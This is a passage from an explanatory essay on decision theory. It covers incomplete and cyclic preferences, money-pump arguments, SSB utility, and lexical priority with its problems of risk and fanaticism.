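The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if it is best according to at least one of the agent's utility functions. A is best on u₁ and B is best on u₂, but C is best on neither, so the rule excludes C. It still excludes C if weighted averages of the two functions are included. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, then A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4. C is never best, because either A or B always scores at least 0.5.

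Lederman finds it hard to accept that Levi's rule forbids C when A, B and C are all available. The rule permits C in a choice between A and C, because C is better on u₂, and in a choice between B and C, because C is better on u₁.

When A and B are both available, tossing a coin between them beats C on both functions. Someone choosing only between A and C has no such option, because any chance of A lowers the score on u₂. If C scored 0.6 on each function, no lottery over A and B would beat it on both, and C would have the highest equal average of u₁ and u₂. Levi's rule would then permit C, provided the set includes that average.

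The disagreement matters most to an agent that cannot randomise, because Aumann's rule excludes C too when the coin toss is available. Aumann's rule might also let an agent swap A+ for B and then B for A, which raises the separate problem of exploitation.

### Preferring a gamble to a sure thing

Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent should prefer the coin toss to C. In Lederman's example, Mira can accept a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She does not prefer either result to what she has, but on average she would gain one matchstick and one marble.

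Suppose that Mira values each extra marble and each extra matchstick equally and is neutral about risk. If a gamble affects only her marbles or only her matchsticks, she is then indifferent between the gamble and its average result. With independence and transitivity, this is enough to show that she should prefer the coin toss to what she has:

1. Mira is indifferent between her present collection and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
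2. By independence, she is indifferent between her collection and a roll of a four-sided die with these results: gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles, lose four marbles.
3. Now improve the two bad results. If she loses four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles, and if she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks. She prefers this improved die roll to her collection.
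4. Two of its four results now include a gain of four marbles, with either no change in matchsticks or a loss of four. Together they are worth a sure gain of four marbles and a loss of two matchsticks. Likewise, the other two are worth a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles.
5. By independence, the improved die roll is therefore exactly as good as the original coin toss, so she prefers the coin toss to her collection.

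This conflicts with a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if someone prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. The principle is appealing because Mira does not enjoy coin tosses for their own sake. If she could not decide when choosing directly between her collection and the two trades, it seems strange that she could decide once a coin toss determines which trade she would get.

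Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance with an example about job offers. One offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably take the first offer, since it has more of both than the coin toss does on average, even if they could not rank it against either result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance is mistaken because it depends only on overall rankings of the prizes and not on the reasons behind them.

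This seems a good explanation for an agent that cares about pay and holiday separately. Lederman remains undecided. He shows that a theory without independence can satisfy Negative Dominance and still treat many ordinary gambles in the usual way, but he has no explanation of why independence should fail for someone as neutral about risk as Mira.

### The dollar in the box

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a similar problem. Suppose someone cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, even with a dollar added to either. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. They must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

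| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

On the multi-utility model, the agent should take the right-hand box. Both boxes offer an even chance of the egg or the album, but the right-hand box also contains a dollar, and every utility function gives either prize a higher value with the dollar. Suppose that, on two utility functions, the egg is worth (1, 0), the album is worth (0, 1), and the dollar adds 0.1 to each value. The left-hand box then has expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), and the right-hand box has (0.6, 0.6).

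But the chooser knows that they would have no preference if they could see inside. If the coin landed heads, they would be comparing the egg with the album and a dollar, and if tails, the album with the egg and a dollar. They cannot rank either pair. So why must they prefer the right-hand box now, when they are certain that learning more would remove that preference? The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield objects that a requirement to take the dollar goes beyond "what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

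Hare describes a rule, deferentialism, that permits taking either box, although he does not accept it. Under this rule, an agent may use a different utility function for each result of the coin toss. Suppose the agent uses u₁ for heads, which assigns 1 to the egg and 0.1 to the album with the dollar, and u₂ for tails, which assigns 1 to the album and 0.1 to the egg with the dollar. The left box then has an expected utility of 1 and the right box 0.1.

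This freedom has odd results even when the prizes are easy to rank. Lederman points out that Mira could turn down a coin toss that would give her a hundred matchsticks on heads and take one away on tails. She could do this by using a function that gives matchsticks very little weight on heads and a great deal on tails.

The problem also arises outside deferentialism. Suppose Mira must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In the matchstick gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the marble gamble, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. She does not prefer the marble gamble's result in either case, so if only these comparisons matter, she may take the matchstick gamble, even though its average gain is zero and the marble gamble's is one marble.

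Hare's argument for taking the dollar uses a third box, which contains the egg plus a dollar if the coin lands heads, and the album plus a dollar if it lands tails. This box is better than the left-hand box however the coin lands. Because the coin is fair, the third box also has the same prizes with the same probabilities as the right-hand box, so the chooser should be indifferent between them. The chooser should therefore prefer the right-hand box to the left-hand one.

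Francis and Gustafsson also argue against the idea that we may always adopt the attitudes we would have if we knew everything. Suppose one ticket wins a dollar if a coin lands heads and another wins a dollar if it lands tails. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between the tickets, even though they would not be indifferent if they knew. So being certain that we would lack an attitude if we knew everything does not always justify lacking it now.

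They also explain where the preference for the dollar comes from. Suppose the two prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. One option gives the legal career if a coin lands heads and the poetic career if it lands tails. The other does the reverse, and one of the two options adds $1 to the salary. When the options are compared, the gain in fulfilment on one side of the coin exactly cancels the loss on the other. The salary difference between the careers cancels in the same way, leaving only the extra dollar.

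Someone who wants to permit the left-hand box could still deny that it makes no difference which career goes with heads. Francis and Gustafsson try to derive this indifference from cases that involve no unrankable prizes. Suppose an agent cannot rank an apple against an orange but prefers both to poison. It should not care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and the same is true of the orange and the poison. Now take three equally likely states:

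| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and one fruit swapped. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent ignores states where two gambles give the same result, so it should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it should then be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These give the same result in state 3, so it should also not care which fruit goes with state 1 and which with state 2. Anyone who accepts both principles but still thinks it permissible to leave the dollar must therefore care which result of a fair coin brings the fruit and which brings the poison.

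## When preferences run in a circle

Someone with cyclic preferences, like the dean's job candidate, ranks every pair of options, unlike someone with a preferential gap, who leaves a pair unranked. But the cyclic preferences form a circle, so they satisfy completeness and violate transitivity.

Most decision theorists regard cyclic preferences as a mistake. In *Nontransitive Preferences*, however, Peter Fishburn calls this view unjustified. He thinks reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings.

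### From agony to mild pain

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin built the best-known example from a long series of painful experiences. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes a version by Rachels in which a single person undergoes one of these:

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony;
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain;
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B;
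- and so on, down to Z: 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain.

Suppose outcome A is a year of agony, and each outcome from B to Z involves slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times longer than the pain before it. Each outcome seems worse than the one before. Few people would accept a century of near-agony to avoid a year of agony, and the same trade looks just as bad further down the list. But Z, which involves only mild pain, also seems better than A, because a year of agony seems worse than mild pain of any length. These judgements form a cycle of 26 outcomes.

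The example works only if the pain becomes mild. If agony has an intensity of 100 and mild pain an intensity of 5, the 25 steps must lower the intensity by 3.8 on average. If each drop were half the size of the one before, the pain would stay close to agony and Z would have no advantage over A.

Rachels (1998) concludes that "better than" is not transitive, and draws on Temkin's account of how this could happen. Different factors may matter in different comparisons, and a large enough difference in degree may amount to a difference in kind. On this account, the longer of two pains is worse when they are almost equally intense, but agony is worse than mild pain however long each lasts. The cycle comes from applying this same standard to every pair, not from a change of mind partway along the series.

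*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a more ordinary example of the same structure. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

### Majorities among criteria

A cycle can also arise among just three options when an agent judges them by several criteria. Fishburn describes an experiment from 1954 in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners ranked as follows on three criteria:

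| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | First | Third | Second |
| Y | Second | First | Third |
| Z | Third | Second | First |

Partner X beats partner Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Each partner is therefore worse than one of the others on two of the three criteria. In every pair, 17 of the 62 students preferred the partner who was better on two criteria, so their preferences were cyclic. The other 45 had transitive preferences.

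In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern among voters. Three voters can each rank three candidates transitively while majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

May's result shows that some people have such preferences, but not that they have good reasons for them. Counting criteria makes most sense for someone like Mira, who has no exchange rate between her marbles and her matchsticks. If a student can rank the partners on looks and on wealth but cannot say how much wealth makes up for plain looks, the student has no scores to add up, but can still count the criteria on which one partner beats another.

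More sophisticated rules have the same problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that compares two candidates only by how each voter ranks those two must produce intransitive results for some sets of voters, unless it is unreasonable in some other way, such as always following one voter. The same mathematics applies to criteria, so an agent who has only a ranking on each criterion must either sometimes accept a gap or a cycle or let one criterion decide everything.

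The possible results of a chance event can take the place of criteria. In another of Fishburn's examples, four bets pay the following amounts in four equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second bet | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third bet | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Fourth bet | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

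All four bets give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so an expected utility maximiser who cares only about the money is indifferent between them. But the first bet pays more than the second in three of the four states. The second does the same against the third, the third against the fourth, and the fourth against the first. Some people prefer the bet that usually pays more, so their preferences form a cycle. Others may have the opposite cycle, because they would bitterly regret winning $7,000 in a state where the other bet paid $10,000.

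### A utility for each pair

No function that scores options one at a time can represent a cycle, but a function that scores pairs can. Let f(x, y) be the strength of an agent's preference for outcome x over outcome y. It is positive if the agent prefers x, negative if they prefer y and zero if they are indifferent. Swapping the outcomes changes only the sign, so f is skew-symmetric: f(x, y) = −f(y, x).

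The job candidate's preferences fit this model if large differences in salary count for more than their share. Suppose that each step up in title is worth 3 points. A salary advantage of $500 is worth 2 points, but one of $1,000 is worth 8. The candidate then prefers A, the full professorship, to B by 3 − 2 = 1 point, and B to C by the same amount. But they prefer C to A by 8 − 6 = 2 points. The table shows the strength of preference for the contract on the left over the one at the top:

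| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two lotteries X and Y, the model averages these strengths over every pair of outcomes, as if the agent drew one outcome from each lottery independently:

F(X, Y) = Σ X(x) · Y(y) · f(x, y).

The sum is over all pairs of outcomes x and y, and the agent prefers X to Y if F(X, Y) is positive. For example, if X is a coin toss between A and B and Y is a sure C, then F(X, Y) = ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½, so the candidate prefers C.

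This is skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility. "Bilinear" means that F is a probability-weighted average over the outcomes of each of its two lotteries. Germain Kreweras first described the model in 1961, and Fishburn later derived it from axioms. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out that the strengths of preference between sure outcomes determine all the others, so the three numbers above determine the candidate's preferences over every lottery on the three contracts.

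Expected utility is the special case in which f(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, so F(X, Y) is the expected utility of X minus that of Y. In the general model, the agent may violate independence as well as transitivity. The candidate prefers B to C, so by independence they should prefer a coin toss between A and B to one between A and C. But F is ¼ × (0 − 2 − 1 + 1) = −½, so they prefer the toss with C in it. This is because F also compares the chance of C in one toss with the chance of A in the other, and the candidate strongly prefers C to A.

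The model keeps continuity but replaces independence with a weaker condition, convexity. Convexity means that an agent who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), adding transitivity to the model's conditions gives weighted linear utility theory, which includes expected utility as a special case.

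### Choosing when every option loses to another

Carlsmith's objection to cyclic preferences was that, whichever of the three options someone chose, they would prefer another. On the SSB model, this need not be true if they can also choose a lottery. Take the mixture that gives A with probability ¼, B with probability ½ and C with probability ¼. The candidate compares it with each contract as follows:

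- against A: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 2 = 0;
- against B: ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0;
- against C: ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0.

The candidate is indifferent between the mixture and each contract, and therefore between the mixture and any other lottery over the contracts. They therefore prefer no available option to the mixture. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability in this mixture is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. B has the highest probability because the strongest preference is between A and C. If all three preferences were equally strong, each contract would have a probability of one third.

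Such a mixture exists for any finite set of outcomes. This can be shown with a game in which two players name outcomes x and y, and the second pays the first f(x, y). Skew-symmetry makes the game fair, because swapping the players only changes the sign of the payment. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a player can randomise so as not to lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The same probabilities give the lottery that no other lottery beats. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) applies this result to agents who receive objects by lottery, and cites a 1971 proof by Hugo Sonnenschein that unbeaten lotteries exist under weaker conditions.

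The mixture is unbeaten only until the candidate draws from it. A candidate who draws B would then prefer A, and must either keep B or start trading. The mixture also does not help when only A and C are available, because the candidate prefers C to any lottery over the two.

For an agent who cannot randomise, *Money-Pump Arguments* considers the uncovered-choice rule, which permits any option that no other option covers. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything on the menu that B is preferred to.

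Suppose the menu contains A, B, C and A−, which is contract A with the $20 fee deducted. The candidate prefers A− to B but not to C. A covers A−, because the candidate prefers A to both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. Nothing covers A. The candidate prefers C to A, but C does not beat B, as A does. Nothing covers B or C for the same reason, so the rule permits all three and excludes only A−, which includes a needless fee.

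The rule permits different options depending on the menu. A candidate facing the first series of trades might accept two swaps, planning to stop at B. But at the third offer, only B and A− are left. Nothing covers A−, and the rule now requires the candidate to pay for it.

### Replies to the charge of exploitability

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to exploit agents who foresee every offer, so anyone who defends cyclic preferences has to reject one of its premises.

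One reply, called self-regulation, is to reject the step-by-step reasoning of backward induction. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any choice that could lead by permissible steps to a result they would not have picked from all those available at the start. The candidate would never pick A− from the full menu, so they refuse to pay the dean $20, and later they accept B. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that the proof against refusing still applies, because a candidate who foresees that refusing will leave them with B prefers A− to B.

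Gustafsson also constructs a money pump that exploits a self-regulating agent. The candidate starts with a ticket that will give them A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter offers to leave them alone for one fee. If they refuse, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers, for two fees, to swap the contract they drew for the one they prefer to it. The candidate would accept the swap whatever they drew, so refusing leads to the same three contracts with the same probabilities, less two fees, and paying one fee now is better. The candidate would not have picked either result over keeping the ticket for free, so self-regulation gives them no reason to avoid one in favour of the other.

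Resolute choice rejects decision-tree separability instead. A resolute candidate plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A, even though at the last offer they would rather have C. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole sequence, and so does not require resoluteness.

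Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational. He compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that someone's present beliefs should match the beliefs they expect to have later. Someone who expects to be drunk and overconfident tonight has good reason to violate Reflection, even though a bookmaker who knew this could profit from bets placed before and after they get drunk. If this comparison holds, it undermines the premise that it is always irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. But the drinker expects their judgement to get worse, while the candidate expects to think clearly at every offer and loses money because of preferences they already have.

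Carlsmith's objection, which Gustafsson also made in a 2013 paper, requires only a single choice among all three contracts and no exploiter. It assumes that someone's preferences between pairs determine what they prefer when all three options are available. Levy rejects this assumption in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014).

Levy uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would then seem cowardly. With all three available, Maurice can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured and not cowardly. One could also remove the cycle by treating a cowardly stay at home as a different outcome from an ordinary one. Levy therefore adds that even someone whose cycle has no such explanation may see one option differently when both of the others are available.

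This is a good answer to the argument from a single choice, but not to the Upfront Money Pump, where every offer comes down to a choice between two results.

### Whether the steps add up

Even someone who could never be exploited might have made a mistake in forming the cycle. They have a reason for each preference, but a reason to prefer one option does not settle which they should prefer all things considered. In the SSB model, f can be written as a difference of utilities exactly when strengths of preference add up along every chain, that is, when f(A, B) + f(B, C) = f(A, C). The candidate's preferences fail this condition, because f(A, B) + f(B, C) is 2 but f(A, C) is −2.

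The mismatch arises because the candidate gives 2 points to each $500 difference but 8 to the $1,000 difference they add up to. If $6,000 is enough to buy a house and $5,500 is not, most of the benefit comes from the second $500, which should then be worth 6 points in the comparison between B and C too. The candidate then prefers C to B by 3 points, and the cycle disappears. To keep the cycle, the candidate must say that the whole difference matters more than its two parts together, without pointing to anything the parts leave out.

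*Money-Pump Arguments* leaves open why anyone would find such a pattern natural. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity* suggests an answer for the pain example, based on similarity. When two options are close in one respect and far apart in another, people tend to ignore the respect in which they are close. When they compare A with B, they notice the extra 99 years and overlook the slight drop in intensity. If they overlook such a drop at each of the 25 steps, they ignore the whole difference between agony and mild pain. The explanation also draws on research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who found that people often give little weight to how long a painful episode lasted.

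The similarity explanation works well for the sugar, where each extra lump moves the taste slightly towards the one the drinker prefers. It is less convincing for each step of the pain example, because someone who gives full weight to the drop in intensity between A and B can still be confident that a hundred times as much pain is worse. The comparison between A and Z is easier to doubt. It requires a judgement about 10⁵⁰ years, when the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, and a person who pictures Z as just a very long time has not compared it with A.

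Rachels and Temkin can reply that the length is irrelevant if no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony. But someone can hold that view and still have transitive preferences if they deny that every step makes things worse. They must then think that, at some point in the series, a slightly milder pain is no worse even though it lasts a hundred times as long.

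## When no amount of one good makes up for another

Someone who thinks that no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony can rank every pair of outcomes without forming a cycle. But if they also refuse every risk of agony, however small, their preferences violate the fourth axiom, continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either of these to sudden death, but prefers one bar for certain to any gamble between two bars and death, however small the risk of death.

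People who cross roads to pick up $10 bills probably do not have such preferences about candy. But similar views are common in ethics, and *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) collects several. Immanuel Kant held that one must keep a promise whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. On the usual reading of John Stuart Mill, intellectual pleasures are better than any quantity of sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Cardinal Newman thought a single minor sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

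Philosophers say that the higher value in such a view has lexical priority, a term from John Rawls. It refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

These views do not violate continuity if they concern only results that are certain. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the view that causing one death is worse than causing any number of mild headaches. An ordinary utility function can express this if each further headache matters less than the one before. Suppose one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on, never reaching −2. If a death has a utility of −2 million, it is worse than any number of headaches. But an agent with this function would accept a risk of death below one in two million to prevent a single headache.

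Smith objects that this function weights people's wellbeing unequally. The second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much. If every headache counts equally, enough of them will outweigh a death, no matter how large a finite number we assign to the death.

### Why one number is not enough

The candy lover's preferences do not fit any utility function, even one that only ranks lotteries. Dean proves this in *Utility Maximization 2* for pairs of numbers (a, b), where a is any real number and b is 1 or 2. The agent prefers the pair with the larger a, and compares b only if the values of a are equal.

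1. Suppose a utility function u represents these preferences. For every a, u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1), so there is an interval between the two.
2. If a′ is greater than a, then u(a′, 1) is greater than u(a, 2). The interval for a′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Since the intervals do not overlap, each a has a rational number of its own.
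4. This is impossible, because one can put all the rational numbers in a numbered list, but not all the real numbers.

For the candy lover, a is the chance of surviving and b is the number of bars a survivor gets. There are only three outcomes, but the chance of surviving can take as many values as there are real numbers, so the proof applies to the lotteries.

Giving death a utility of minus infinity does not help. Smith considers a doctor who must choose between medicines for a disease that is fatal without treatment. One medicine has a 20% chance of killing the patient and another has a one in 100 million chance. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so both medicines have the same expected utility, and the theory permits the doctor to use either.

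### Utilities with several components

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that when continuity fails, an ordered list of utility functions replaces the single one. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_d such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u₁, breaks exact ties by the expected value of u₂, and so on. If there is only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

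Suppose the doctor gives a death the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), and the medicines have these side effects:

| Medicine | Chance of death | Expected number of headaches | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0 | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second | 0.01 | 3 | (−0.01, −3) |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | (−0.01, −1) |

The first medicine ranks below the other two because −0.2 is lower than −0.01, even though it causes no headaches. The second and third tie on the chance of death, so the doctor compares headaches and chooses the third.

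The doctor's preferences leave us more choice over these numbers than we have with ordinary utilities. Besides changing the zero and unit of each component, we can add any multiple of the first component to the second. For example, we could also count each death as 50 headaches in the second component. This would subtract 0.5 from the second component for both the second and third medicines, without changing their order. The order never changes because the second component matters only between lotteries that tie on the first, and the second components of tied lotteries change by the same amount.

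A triangle helps to explain why the theorem holds. Its corners are the three sure outcomes (two bars, one bar and death), and each point in it is a lottery over them. By independence, if a move improves one lottery, the same move improves any other, so a straight line separates the directions that make things better from those that make things worse. If continuity holds, the agent is indifferent to moves along the line, and one utility function is enough. The candy lover is not indifferent, because moves along their line change the chance of a second bar while the risk of death stays the same. A second utility function is needed to represent their preference for a second bar.

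*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a general proof along these lines. Each new function deals with the directions that the earlier ones left undecided, and the space of undecided directions loses at least one dimension each time. An agent therefore never needs more than n − 1 functions when there are n outcomes, but it may need infinitely many when there are infinitely many outcomes.

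The model also has uses outside ethics. Blume and colleagues describe an investor, first modelled by the economist John Chipman, who minimises the chance of bankruptcy and considers expected wealth only when two portfolios are equally likely to lead to it. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two components are enough when one outcome is so bad that the agent will accept no risk of it, as long as continuity holds among the other outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes the same structure for AI systems, with instructions to shut down taking priority over other tasks.

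### When the lower value never decides

Exact ties are rare outside examples. Suppose a friend has a headache and the nearest painkillers are a short drive away. In Smith's version, the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. Driving has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0), while leaving the friend in pain has a utility of (0, −1). The lexicographic agent must stay at home, and would have to even if the painkillers could cure a billion people.

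Staying at home carries risks too, but unless they exactly equal the risks of driving, the first component still determines the choice. Almost everything anyone does slightly changes the chance that somebody dies, so an agent with these preferences would nearly always act as if it were maximising the expected value of u₁ alone, and headaches would almost never affect its choices.

Huemer argues that a believer in lexical priority has only three ways to deal with risk. One is to let any chance of affecting the higher value override the lower one, as the lexicographic agent does. Someone who thinks a masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare would then have to donate only to art schools, because paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece. Another way is to apply the priority only when the effect on the higher value is certain, but almost nothing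 is certain, so the priority would almost never apply.

The remaining option is to set a threshold, so that nothing can justify a risk of death above, say, 1%, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk. Two independent acts that each carry a risk of 0.9% may then each be permissible, whether or not the agent does the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer finds this paradoxical, since neither act changes the effects of the other.

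Saying that the first act uses up some of the permitted risk, so that the second is no longer permissible, has strange results when many people act. Suppose juries convict only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below one in 100,000. If that chance is close to the limit in each of a million trials, the courts will almost certainly convict at least one innocent person. A limit on the total risk would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system. If each juror instead had to count only the risks from their own verdicts, two jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof because one of them had served before.

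Applying the threshold separately to each possible victim avoids this problem, since a court can convict some innocent people while exposing each individual to only a small risk. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

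Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, and hope to avoid the problem of uncertainty because people can be certain of their own intentions. But someone may intend to harm a person who is probably, though not certainly, guilty, so these absolutists still need to know how likely innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

Smith sets the threshold much lower and uses it differently. The agent ignores any outcome whose probability is below, say, one in 50 million, rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and then compares expected utilities component by component. The drive to the pharmacy now has an expected utility of (0, 0), which is better than the (0, −1) of leaving the friend in pain. A medicine with a 1% chance of killing the patient still counts as dangerous, because 1% is far above the threshold.

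This gives sensible answers in both cases, but the answers depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we distinguish deaths by the exact moment they happen, a 1% chance of death becomes a million chances of one in 100 million, and the agent would ignore every one of them. Smith recognises that ignoring small risks could undermine the whole framework, and proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

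Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why it is hard to find a value function that lets benefits justify small risks but never large ones. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk. The first function for headaches avoids this problem because their total disutility never reaches −2. If a death counts as −2 million, no number of headaches justifies a risk of death above one in a million, but enough of them can justify any smaller risk. Kant or Anscombe would probably want something closer to absolute priority, but this function satisfies all four axioms and permits the small risk of driving to the pharmacy.

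### Paying for an arbitrarily small change

*Money-Pump Arguments* tests violations of continuity with two schemes. One of them, the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, is for agents like the candy lover, who think one outcome is too bad to risk. Suppose the candy lover would pay ten cents to have two bars instead of one, and so prefers two bars less ten cents to one bar. The candy lover also prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, the candy lover prefers two bars less ten cents to any such gamble.

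Now suppose they hold a ticket that gives them two bars with probability q and death otherwise. An exploiter offers to swap the ticket for two guaranteed bars, for a fee of ten cents. They accept and pay the same fee however close q is to 1, whether the chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump is a way to exploit an agent who thinks one outcome is so good that any chance of it is better than some smaller gain. Someone who felt this way about eternal life would pay ten cents for a ticket with any chance of it, however small, and the exploiter would almost certainly never have to provide anything in return.

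Unlike the job candidate in the Upfront Money Pump, who pays for nothing, these agents get a slightly better chance of what they value most. The exploiter can make that improvement as small as they like, but not zero, so Gustafsson calls the argument only "almost" a money pump. It needs the further principle that a rational agent does not pay a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to end up with just what it could have had for free, minus the payment. Gustafsson concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the rule against paying for nothing, but still finds it compelling.

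The agent can answer that it values the higher good infinitely more than ten cents, so even a tiny improvement is worth the price. Gustafsson replies that it should then be willing to pay any finite amount for that improvement, which seems fanatical. That describes the preference fairly, but someone who gives life absolute priority over money has already accepted it. The pumps therefore add little to the example of the drive to the pharmacy. They show how much the agent would give up for a tiny reduction in risk, but the agent loses nothing by its own standards.

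### Tiny chances of enormous value

Continuity can also fail even when every outcome has a finite utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the prize has a utility of 2ⁿ. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite value.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for finite lotteries does not cover this gamble, which has infinitely many possible prizes. If an agent values the gamble at its infinite sum, it prefers the gamble to any single prize. It must also prefer a one in a million chance of playing to any single prize, since a millionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. However small the chance of playing, as long as it is above zero, it is then no worse than a modest prize, so continuity fails.

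The St Petersburg paradox disappears if each extra dollar adds sufficiently less utility than the one before, but it returns if the prizes are large enough in utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists have therefore concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Others compare gambles differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Petrograd game, which pays $1 more than the St Petersburg gamble whatever happens. If utility is proportional to money, both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility does not favour either. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's rule averages the difference between the two games over every possible result. The Petrograd game is better by this rule because the difference is always $1.

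Whether utility has an upper limit also matters for gambles with only a few outcomes. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much one should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. Fanaticism is the view that any finite sacrifice can be worth making for such a chance if the gain is large enough. An agent whose utility has no upper limit is fanatical, even though its preferences over finite lotteries satisfy continuity.

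*Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how a series of trades that each look reasonable can lead to almost certain death. Someone is offered ten years of happy life with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. They can then exchange this for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each further offer also multiplies the length of life by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. If they stop at the tenth offer, they have a 99% chance of living ten billion years, but by the 50,000th their chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹.

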